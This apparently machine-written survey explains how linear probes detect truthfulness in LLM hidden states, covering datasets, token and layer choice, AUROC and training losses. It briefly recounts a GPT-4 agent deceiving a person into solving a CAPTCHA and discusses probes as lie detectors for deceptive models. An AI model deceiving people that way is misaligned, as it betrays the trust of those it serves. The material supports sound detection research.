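# Linear probes for truthfulness in the hidden states of large language models

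## What a truth probe is and what it is trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that separates true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a language model, not the text the model produces. To build one, researchers give the model sentences they already know to be true or false and record these internal numbers, called activations. They then look for a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction, that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

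Truth probes are appealing because a model's output can be a poor guide to what the model has stored. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters miss. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to be vision-impaired. The agent's scratchpad shows that it was making up an excuse. If the activations carry a signal of truth that is missing from the output, software could flag or delete a false sentence as soon as it appears, as *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) proposes.

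### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The longest phase of training adjusts the model's weights to improve these predictions. No one labels sentences as true or false in that phase, so any signal of truth inside the model is a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

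Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

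This running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Anything an early layer computes about a sentence must therefore go through the residual stream to reach a later layer, so it is the natural place to look for information about whether the sentence is true.

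Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers. A typical probe uses one of these hidden states.

Attention in these models is causal, so the computation at each position can use that position and earlier ones, but not later ones. The word "baseball" can therefore shift the vector for "bat" away from the animal only if it comes before "bat". Similarly, in "The city of Paris is in France.", the hidden state over "Paris" cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because there is no claim yet at that point. The hidden state over the full stop can depend on every word, so Poulis and colleagues, like most of their predecessors, use the hidden state over the final token.

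### The probe itself

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of the same length that the probe learns, and b is a single learned number. The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and b = −0.3, the score w · h + b is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The vector w is the truth direction, and b only moves the cut-off.

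Many researchers omit b and instead subtract the average training vector μ from every hidden state, which is equivalent to setting b = −w · μ. A separate section discusses how to choose w.

Researchers use a linear probe because it can do almost no computing of its own. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state. If it can separate true statements from false ones, the hidden state must already hold that distinction in an accessible form. A large neural network used as the probe might work out the answer itself.

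Researchers often use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to convert the score to a value between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability that the statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn against treating it as one. A value of 0.5 might mean that the model does not represent the statement as clearly true or false, or that the probe cannot separate true from false statements of that kind, and the value alone does not show which.

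### Origins

Four papers from 2022 and 2023 established how truth probes are trained. Burns and colleagues used no truth labels. They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then searched for a direction that gave the two versions confident, opposite scores. This method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labeled sentences covering six topics, and always tested on a topic they had left out of training. Their classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and its average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) fitted linear probes to the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions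 that invite popular misconceptions. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, and the paper reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark left out tricky material and asked whether a truth direction exists for plain facts.

### The standard training statements

Researchers still routinely use these datasets. The statements in each dataset follow a fixed template, so they differ mainly in their subject matter and whether they are true.

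| Dataset | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
| Cities, negated | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | The city of Sevastopol is not in Ukraine. |
| Spanish-English translations | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. |
| Translations, negated | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | The Spanish word 'imaginar' does not mean 'to imagine'. |
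| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |
| Smaller than | Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one. | Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one. |
| Conjunctions of cities | It is the case both that the city of Baghdad is in Iraq and that the city of Toronto is in Canada. | It is the case both that the city of Baghdad is in Iraq and that the city of Toronto is in Poland. |

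A matching set joins two city statements with "or".

The datasets are built to rule out some simple cues that a probe could use instead of truth. In the false city statements, Marks and Tegmark drew each country as often as it occurs in the true ones. If they had drawn countries evenly from a list, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true, because China has so many large cities, and a probe could score well by recognising the word. In the conjunctions, each half is true independently with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. The comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, which is the size of each comparison set.

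The researchers chose simple statements that their models were very likely to get right, because when a probe fails on hard questions, nobody can tell whether the model lacks a truth direction or just lacks the facts. They also wanted to avoid disputed statements, which is difficult even for the locations of cities, since Russia has claimed Sevastopol since 2014. For harder tests, they used other researchers' collections, which include statements such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true.

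Because these sets use plain facts, nearly every true statement in them is also uncontroversial and widely believed. A probe that detects widely believed statements would therefore do just as well on them as a probe that detects true ones, a limitation Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

### From statements to a tested probe

To train a probe on the city statements, the researchers run each labelled sentence through LLaMA-2-13B once, from the first layer to the last, which is called a forward pass. The model's weights stay fixed. From each pass they keep only one vector, the hidden state at layer 15 over the closing full stop, and mark it true or false to match the sentence. They fit w on a random 80% of these vectors, the training set, and test it on the remaining 20%, the held-out test set.

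Probes are tested on held-out statements because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental features of its training sentences. A good result is stronger evidence the more the test data differ from the training data. A random split leaves the same template and the same countries on both sides. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps every wording of a question on the same side of the split. Holding out a whole topic makes the test harder, and using another dataset makes it harder still. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, which is difficult to explain by memorised wording.

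Papers on truth probes often report accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.5. Accuracy is the share of statements on the correct side of a cut-off, here zero, with true statements above it and false ones below. Only the false statement at 0.6 is on the wrong side, so accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off and is the share of true–false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. This is the case for eight of the nine pairs here, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores the false statements higher.

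Adding 3 to all six scores makes every statement count as true, so accuracy drops to 50% while AUROC stays at 0.89. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a shift like this when a probe trained on plain sentences is applied to the same kind of sentence inside a chat format. It finds that the offset changes but the direction does not. Researchers who move a probe from one setting to another therefore tend to report AUROC. Even with a good AUROC, anyone who wants to flag individual sentences has to find a new cut-off.

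AUROC can also show whether a probe improves on the model's own confidence in its answer, which is available without training a probe. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares the two on fifteen models, using only the half of the items on which each model is most confident. On the Marks and Tegmark data, one common type of probe had a higher AUROC than the model's confidence in all fifteen models, and another type did in eleven. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of the confident answers were wrong, both types had a higher AUROC in every model, with median gains of 0.18 and 0.30. The probes therefore detect information that is missing from the model's output.

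### What the label can mean

Every probe learns from labels, and the label "true" can mean at least four different things. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a model may have stored a different city.

| Situation | True in the world? | Does the model represent it as true? | Is the model's answer correct? | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher feeds in "Sydney is the capital"; the model has stored Canberra | No | No | No answer given | Does not apply |
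| The model answers "Sydney", having stored Sydney | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model answers "Sydney" to deceive, having stored Canberra | No | No | No | No |
| The model answers "Canberra" to deceive, having stored Sydney | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Truth in the world is the easiest label to get, because researchers can look it up in an atlas or a dictionary. They train most truth probes on this label, using sentences that a person writes and the model only processes (the first row).

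What the model represents as true is harder to establish, because no reference book lists it, so researchers infer it from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts something as a model's belief if the model gives the same answer to several neutral questions, with no pressure to say otherwise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discards any question on which the model disagrees with the facts. For the remaining questions, truth in the world and the model's default belief give identical labels.

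In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) label each example by whether the model's own answer is correct. They let the model answer freely, compare its answer with a reference answer, mark it 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and leave out refusals. The same questions therefore produce a different dataset for each model. The false examples are mistakes the model actually made, unlike "The city of Baghdad is in China", which a model may be able to recognize as false. A probe that works on one kind of false example may not work on the other.

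A model is honest when what it says matches what it represents as true, whether or not that is correct. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that departs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it, so a badly informed model can still be honest. Researchers often label honesty training data by whether the prompt told the model to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) objects that an instruction to deceive is not the same as a lie, and the difference matters when probes trained on such data are used as lie detectors.

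Simple statements about well-known facts are useful because it makes little difference whether their labels reflect truth in the world or the model's own view. The choice matters more when the facts are obscure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no view on it, and the probe still receives the label "false". They also built sentences about places that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A probe with only two possible answers has to classify these sentences as true or false too, and in their tests such probes often did so with confidence.

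## Which tokens to read

A ten-token sentence has ten hidden states at each layer, and most of them are useless for probing truth because the claim is still incomplete at those tokens. The claim boundary is the token that completes the claim, usually its last word or the punctuation after it.

Reading too late can mix information about the claim with information about the text that follows it. In a long answer, the final token may come several sentences after the fact a researcher wants to check.

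### The patching experiment

Marks and Tegmark searched for useful positions by moving hidden states from one prompt to another and watching which moves changed the model's answer. Researchers call this technique activation patching. The prompt contains three statements. The first two, that Tokyo is in Japan and that Hanoi is in Poland, come with the labels TRUE and FALSE. The third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", stops at "This statement is:", and the model has to supply the label. A second prompt is identical except that "Toronto" replaces "Chicago", which makes the third statement true. The experiment then runs as follows:

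1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the hidden state at every token and every layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer overwrite the hidden state with the saved one. Everything after that point is computed from the new vector.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
4. Repeat for every combination of token and layer.

Suppose that, without any swap, the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE a probability of 0.8 on the Chicago prompt. The difference of the natural logarithms is −2.1. If swapping a single vector changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, the difference rises to 1.3 and the answer reverses. Swaps at tokens before "Chicago" have no effect, because the two prompts are the same up to that word.

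In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps mattered in three places. The first was over the name of the city, where the hidden state probably just identifies the city, so the swap amounts to writing "Toronto". The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its label. When Marks and Tegmark converted those hidden states directly into next-token scores, the top candidates were words like "true", "True" and "TRUE". The third group, which matters for probes, was between these, over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. By then the statement is complete but the model has not yet started on its answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these hidden states store whether the statement is true, and they took their probe's input from the full stop, at the latest layer in this group.

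Patching is useful for finding which hidden states to probe, but it doesn't show what information they contain. A hidden state that recorded only that a particular city and country go together would pass the same test. Patching also uses a prompt that requests a verdict, whereas the probes are applied to plain statements with no examples or request for a label. The probes therefore have to be tested separately on those statements.

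### Why the full stop rather than the last word

Language models often store information about a clause in the hidden states at the punctuation that ends it, which is called summarisation. Earlier work on how models represent sentiment also found this. The last word of a statement also comes after all or nearly all of the rest of the claim, and the patching experiment found influential hidden states there too.

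The argument for reading punctuation is that every full stop enters the residual stream as the same vector, so any difference between two statements at the full stop must come from their context. The words "China" and "France" start from different vectors, and this difference remains in the sum because the layers add to a token's starting vector but never replace it. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster, whether true or false. Reading the full stop reduces this problem but does not remove it, since attention can still copy the identity of "China" forward.

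Summarisation is also less dependable than the convention suggests. The 7B and 13B LLaMA-2 models showed it in the patching tests. The 70B model showed it for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. A position that works for one model and template therefore needs to be checked again when either changes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad go further and list last-token reading among three flawed assumptions in the field. Reading "Boston is in the US." at the full stop assumes that the model has carried the whole signal there from the position where the claim was settled. They would look for the signal at that earlier position.

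### Exact answer tokens

The problem is worse when the model writes its own text, because the answer usually continues past the claim. Orgad and colleagues give the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", which may have moved on to the city's architecture by the last token. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring any later text. In this example, the exact answer is "Hartford". The question already supplies the rest of the claim, so the claim is complete at the last token of the name.

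Simple rules can locate these tokens automatically if the set of possible answers is small. For open questions, the software first searches the response for the reference answer. If the reference answer is missing, the software prompts Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to copy the short answer out of the long one, then checks that the copied text occurs in the response. It tries up to five times, and the researchers drop any question that still has no valid extraction. When four models each extracted answers from 1,000 of their own responses to trivia questions, they succeeded on 95% to 99% of them.

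The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each position, using validation data to choose the best layer for each. The probes read the output of the feed-forward part of a layer. Preliminary tests on the residual stream did not give significantly different results. The table shows AUROC for two chat models on TriviaQA (trivia questions), WinoBias (working out which person a pronoun refers to) and a set of arithmetic word problems.

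| Position | Mistral-7B-Instruct: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Token after the exact answer | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Second-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
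| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The truthfulness signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question. It weakens as the model starts to write, peaks at the answer, then drops and recovers a little at the end of the response. If the answer has several tokens, probes work better on the last one than on the first. The token right after the answer works about as well as the answer's last token, which fits the idea that information about a claim is still available just after the claim ends.

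The gain is large in most of the table, but not everywhere. For the base version of Mistral-7B (the model before chat training), moving from the last generated token to the exact answer raised AUROC on TriviaQA only from 0.83 to 0.84. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same model's probe did better at the end of the question, 0.88 against 0.84. The comparison for open questions may also be flawed, because the software finds most correct answers by matching the reference text and wrong ones by asking a language model. If the two methods tend to stop at slightly different tokens, a probe could learn part of that difference. Using one extractor for every answer would rule this out. The paper mentions this option but doesn't use it, to save computing.

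A probe that reads the end of the question, before the model has written a word, can only predict whether the model is likely to answer correctly. The AUROC of 0.76 measures how well it does this. If the model answers "Hartford" in one sample and "New Haven" in the next, the hidden state at the end of the question is identical in both, so no probe there can tell the right answer from the wrong one.

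Forecasts made before the answer can still be useful. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) inserted a few learned vectors into the model's input and trained them together with the probe, leaving the model's own weights fixed. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on three question sets. In eight of the nine combinations, this probe did better when applied before the answer than an ordinary linear probe applied near the end of it. Only the early probe had the extra vectors, so the result is no reason to prefer the early position. It does mean that a poor score at some position may be partly due to the probe.

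### What the answer token draws on

The hidden state over "Hartford" can contain information from both the question and the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources in twelve models on four question sets, mainly by attention knockout. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". The researchers set all attention from later positions to these tokens to zero, in every layer up to the one the probe reads, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. If it did, they called the example question-anchored, and if not, answer-anchored.

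Probe outputs changed a lot in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Part of that gap follows from the sorting rule, since the first group consists of the examples whose verdict changed. Two further tests are more convincing because they use different interventions. In one test, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of another question, so that the answer no longer fit. The probe's verdict flipped much more often for question-anchored examples. In the other test, they ran the model on the answer alone, and scores for answer-anchored examples stayed almost the same.

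Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known people and places. For obscure people and places, the probe seems to rely on features of the answer text. A probe applied to an answer without its question therefore loses information in the cases where the model is most accurate.

It can also help to treat the two kinds of example separately. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an ordinary probe on Llama-3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.70. Using a separate probe for each kind, weighted by a third probe that predicts the kind, reached 0.75. Rescaling the attention from answer to question reached 0.79, but this method changes the hidden states before the probe is applied.

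### Using many tokens at once

Choosing one token requires knowing where the claim ends. Several methods try to avoid this by using every token.

The simplest option is to average the hidden states over the whole text. Because the probe is linear, scoring the average hidden state gives the same number as averaging the scores of the individual tokens. If a false claim shifts the scores of two tokens by 1 each, the average shifts by only 0.1 in a twenty-token text, and by less in a longer one.

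Another option is to train on every token and give each one the label of its statement, but this puts contradictory examples into the training set. The opening tokens of "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and of its true counterpart have identical hidden states but opposite labels, so no probe can fit both. Training only on the last token avoids the contradiction but makes the probe's scores on other tokens hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that such probes assign confident scores to "the", "city" and "of", before there is anything to judge true or false.

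#### The span-maximum loss

More precise labels help. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to check long model answers against web searches and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe gives every token i a probability p_i that it belongs to a made-up item, so here a high score means false.

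Even a marked span is usually longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a loss that treats all the tokens alike would push the probe to call "born" false. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over marked spans s. The label y is 1 for a made-up item and 0 otherwise, including for tokens outside any span. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The weight w_i is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, because ordinary tokens greatly outnumber marked ones.

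A false span might have four tokens, "born", "in", "20" and "02", with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-by-token loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, nearly all of it from the first three tokens, which contain no error. The span-maximum loss uses only the highest score and is 0.11. If the same span were true, the span-maximum loss would be −ln(0.1) = 2.30. A low span-maximum loss therefore requires only one high-scoring token in a false span, but low scores on every token in a true span.

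During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting weight from the token-by-token part to the maximum. The token-by-token part comes first because early in training the probe's highest-scoring token is still largely due to chance.

On long factual answers, linear probes trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, while no measure based on the model's own uncertainty exceeded 0.76. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of supported items, the probes detected 59% of made-up items for the 8B model and 65% for the 70B model. Probes trained only on short trivia answers fell about 0.10 behind on long text, whereas probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on short answers.

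When a span is scored by its highest-scoring token, adding tokens can raise the score but never lower it, so long spans tend to look more suspicious for reasons unrelated to truth. The same problem arises when the researchers score a whole mathematical solution by its highest-scoring token.

#### Multiple-instance learning

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad start from statement labels alone and let the training procedure find the tokens. Multiple-instance learning treats each statement as a bag of tokens. A bag is positive if at least one token in it carries the signal, and negative if none does. Their method, sAwMIL, trains a linear classifier in three stages:

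1. Fit a classifier to whole bags, so that it learns to pick out the few informative tokens in the positive ones.
2. Score every token in the positive bags and keep the top fraction η. With 1,000 such tokens and η = 0.1, that leaves 100. Then discard any that come before the claim is settled. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can stay.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on single tokens, with the surviving ones as positives and all the rest as negatives.

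This is similar to taking the maximum over the span, since one high-scoring token is enough to make an example positive. But for the second stage, someone still has to mark where the claim is settled. This is easy with fixed templates, where the position is always the same, and much harder in free text.

The method also adds a third label, "neither". A statement counts as true if the model's stored knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. The sentences about invented places, and similar ones about invented drugs and words, serve as training examples for "neither". The method trains one probe per label and combines the three outputs into probabilities. Conformal prediction then turns these into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. If the set contains both "true" and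 "neither", the probes could not distinguish between those two labels for that statement.

### The first and later tokens of a false span

When an error spans several tokens, some of them may carry more evidence of it than others. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined answers, summaries and data descriptions by four chat models, in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages, typically six to eight tokens long. Snel and Oh used the model's uncertainty about each token to distinguish these passages from ordinary text. The AUROC was nearly 0.8 for the first token of a passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The result for first tokens varied a lot between responses.

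An example from Orgad and colleagues suggests why. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct thirty times which French Canadian became prime minister in 1968. It answered "Jean Chrétien" 21 times and the correct "Pierre Elliott Trudeau" four times. The model chooses between candidates when it writes the first name. After "Jean", the surname is easy to predict, so the uncertainty is gone even though the answer is wrong.

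This need not conflict with the finding that probes do best on the last token of an answer, because the two studies measured different things. Snel and Oh used output probabilities, which show how open the choice of the next token was. The probes read hidden states, which can reflect whether a finished answer fits the question. Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states might show an even stronger first-token effect, but they did not test this. Until someone does, their result is a reason to include the start of a span among the candidate positions, along with its end.

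### A worked example

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, and she won three Nobel Prizes" makes three claims, and the last is false because she won two. In the table below, the decisive token is the one whose change would change whether the claim is true.

| Claim | True? | Decisive token | Claim boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Yes | "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" |
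| She was born in 1867 | Yes | The last piece of "1867" | The comma after it |
| She won three Nobel Prizes | No | "three" | "Prizes", or the full stop after it |

The two positions are the same for the place of birth, but the year can span more than one token. Some tokenizers split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1867 becomes "186" and "7". A probe at "186" would be classifying an incomplete number, since those digits fix the decade but not the year.

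In the third claim, the decisive token, "three", comes before the boundary. The sentence could still continue as "three scientific medals", so the hidden state at "three" cannot settle whether the claim about Nobel Prizes is true, though it may contain a hint if the model already expects "Nobel" to come next. The token to read is therefore "Prizes". If the sentence answers the question "How many Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?", however, the question has already supplied "Nobel Prizes", so "three" completes the claim and is also the exact answer token.

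The hidden state at the final full stop can draw on all three claims, and it can represent that the whole sentence is false because one of them is false. Marks and Tegmark found that, in the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false conjunctions of two city statements separate at the closing punctuation. But a probe trained on single claims may respond mostly to the most recent claim, or to some blend of two true claims and a false one. Even if the probe correctly classifies the sentence as false, its score doesn't identify whether the error is the city, the year or the number of prizes. Correcting the sentence requires three readings, at "Warsaw", at the comma and at "Prizes", although the later two may still be affected by the claims before them.

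### Choosing a position in practice

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Decide what the label describes: a whole statement, an answer to a question or one claim in a longer text.
2. For single statements, end them all with the same punctuation mark and read the hidden state over it. Try the last word as well.
3. For answers, keep the question in the prompt, find the exact answer and read its last token. Try the token after it too.
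4. For longer text, split it into claims and read each at its boundary. If the boundaries are uncertain, mark a span for each claim and train with the span-maximum loss.
5. Choose between the candidates on validation data, together with the layer, and keep the test data out of that choice.
6. Use the same rule to find the token in training and in use. A search for the reference answer works only in training, because in use nobody has the reference answer.

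The procedure can fail when a claim extends over two sentences, as in "Curie won several Nobel Prizes. There were three of them." The first sentence is true. The second contains the error but makes sense only with the first, so it cannot be scored alone. The procedure can also fail when a model corrects itself. If an answer reads "Sydney, or rather Canberra", the definition of exact answer tokens selects "Sydney" and leaves out the correction.

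Other errors have no decisive token. Obeso and colleagues give the example "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy and the year are real and only the connection between them may be wrong. In such cases, their annotation system marked the whole phrase. Of all the spans it marked, half were longer than about five tokens and a tenth were longer than about thirteen.

Tokenizers cause mistakes that are harder to notice. In "means 'to imagine'.", the closing quotation mark and the full stop may form a single token, so code that searches for a separate full stop finds nothing or selects the wrong token. The tokenizer may also split a name into several tokens, the first of which appears in many people's names. Printing the selected token for a few dozen examples before training a probe helps catch these mistakes.

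Finally, the software that finds or labels the tokens makes errors. In a manual check by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the right answer tokens 96.6% of the time. Finding made-up items in long text was harder. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, their annotation system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Orgad and colleagues discard answers from which the software could not extract anything. This keeps the training labels cleaner, but the reported AUROC then excludes those answers. In use, they still need a score, or at least a warning that they have none.

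## Which layer to read and how a truth direction forms

After choosing a token, researchers must also choose a layer. The earliest layers are of little use. Marks and Tegmark found no separation between true and false statements there. Separation emerged rapidly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for conjunctions. Many later layers look usable, but the truth direction is not the same in all of them.

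### Choosing a layer

Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by causal patching, taking the last one where swapping the hidden state at the full stop still changed the model's answer. Patching tests whether that hidden state affects the answer, but a probe only needs it to separate true statements from false ones. It may still do so after attention has copied the truth signal to the end of the prompt, when a swap at the full stop no longer changes the answer.

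A cheaper criterion compares how far apart the two groups are with how spread out each one is. Poulis and colleagues give the formula for a single layer:

R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

The numerator of R is the between-class variance, where μ_true and μ_false are the average hidden states of the true and false statements and μ is the overall average. The denominator is the within-class variance, the spread inside each group. Both are averaged over the hidden state's dimensions. Researchers compute R at every layer and choose the layer where it is highest. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B this way, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arrived at the same layer for Llama-3.1-8B. But in Llama-2-7B, the second paper found a peak only for Spanish translations, so the criterion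 gave little guidance on other topics.

Because R averages over every dimension, it can miss a narrow but clean signal. Take two imaginary layers with 100 numbers per hidden state and normally distributed variation:

- In layer A, truth affects one number, which averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 99 vary independently of truth, each with a variance of 1. R is about 0.01, yet a probe that reads the one useful number makes almost no errors.
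- In layer B, all 100 numbers average 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, each with a variance of 1, but they rise and fall together, so 99 of them add nothing. R is 0.25, and no linear probe can exceed an AUROC of 0.76.

The criterion picks layer B. Something similar can happen in real models. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes work well on both one-step sums and plain city statements, but the truth direction for the sums accounts for only 1% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 17% for the city statements.

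The most direct method is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Li and colleagues did this for single attention heads and found the best one in layer 14, while many others did no better than chance. The best of many layers will look good partly by luck. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He swapped the labels at random within pairs, repeated the whole search over layers, and recorded the best AUROC. Over many repetitions, the best AUROC averaged 0.59 instead of 0.5, and one in twenty exceeded 0.66. The real labels gave 0.94, which is too high to be explained by luck, but 0.65 on so few pairs would mean little.

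Validation accuracy also doesn't help in choosing between layers that all score near the maximum. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for city statements are almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but those from layers 4 to 10 rank negated city statements almost exactly backwards, for reasons a later section explains. A second dataset with different wording therefore helps more in choosing a layer than additional statements of the same kind.

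The best layer to probe varies across studies and models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers, while *DePass* (2025) finds that it rises with depth and often exceeds 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Vicidomini compared fourteen small models on the same data and found that the peak ranged from block 10 of 28 to block 20 of 32.

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single layer by training a probe on an attention head at every layer and averaging the scores. This method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and learning a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. But the gain may not be general. When Vicidomini gave a classifier information from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the best single layer's. Averaging also includes the early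 layers, whose probes may respond to something other than truth.

### Harder statements separate later

Most earlier work fixed one layer and used simple facts. Poulis and colleagues instead trained a probe at every layer and used nine tasks that need progressively more steps to check.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes separable |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
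| F1: negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle |
| F2: two facts | Two city statements joined by "and" | Early to middle |
| F3: counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| F4: counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the five listed cities are in Germany. | Late |
| F5: two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | Late |
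| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Late |

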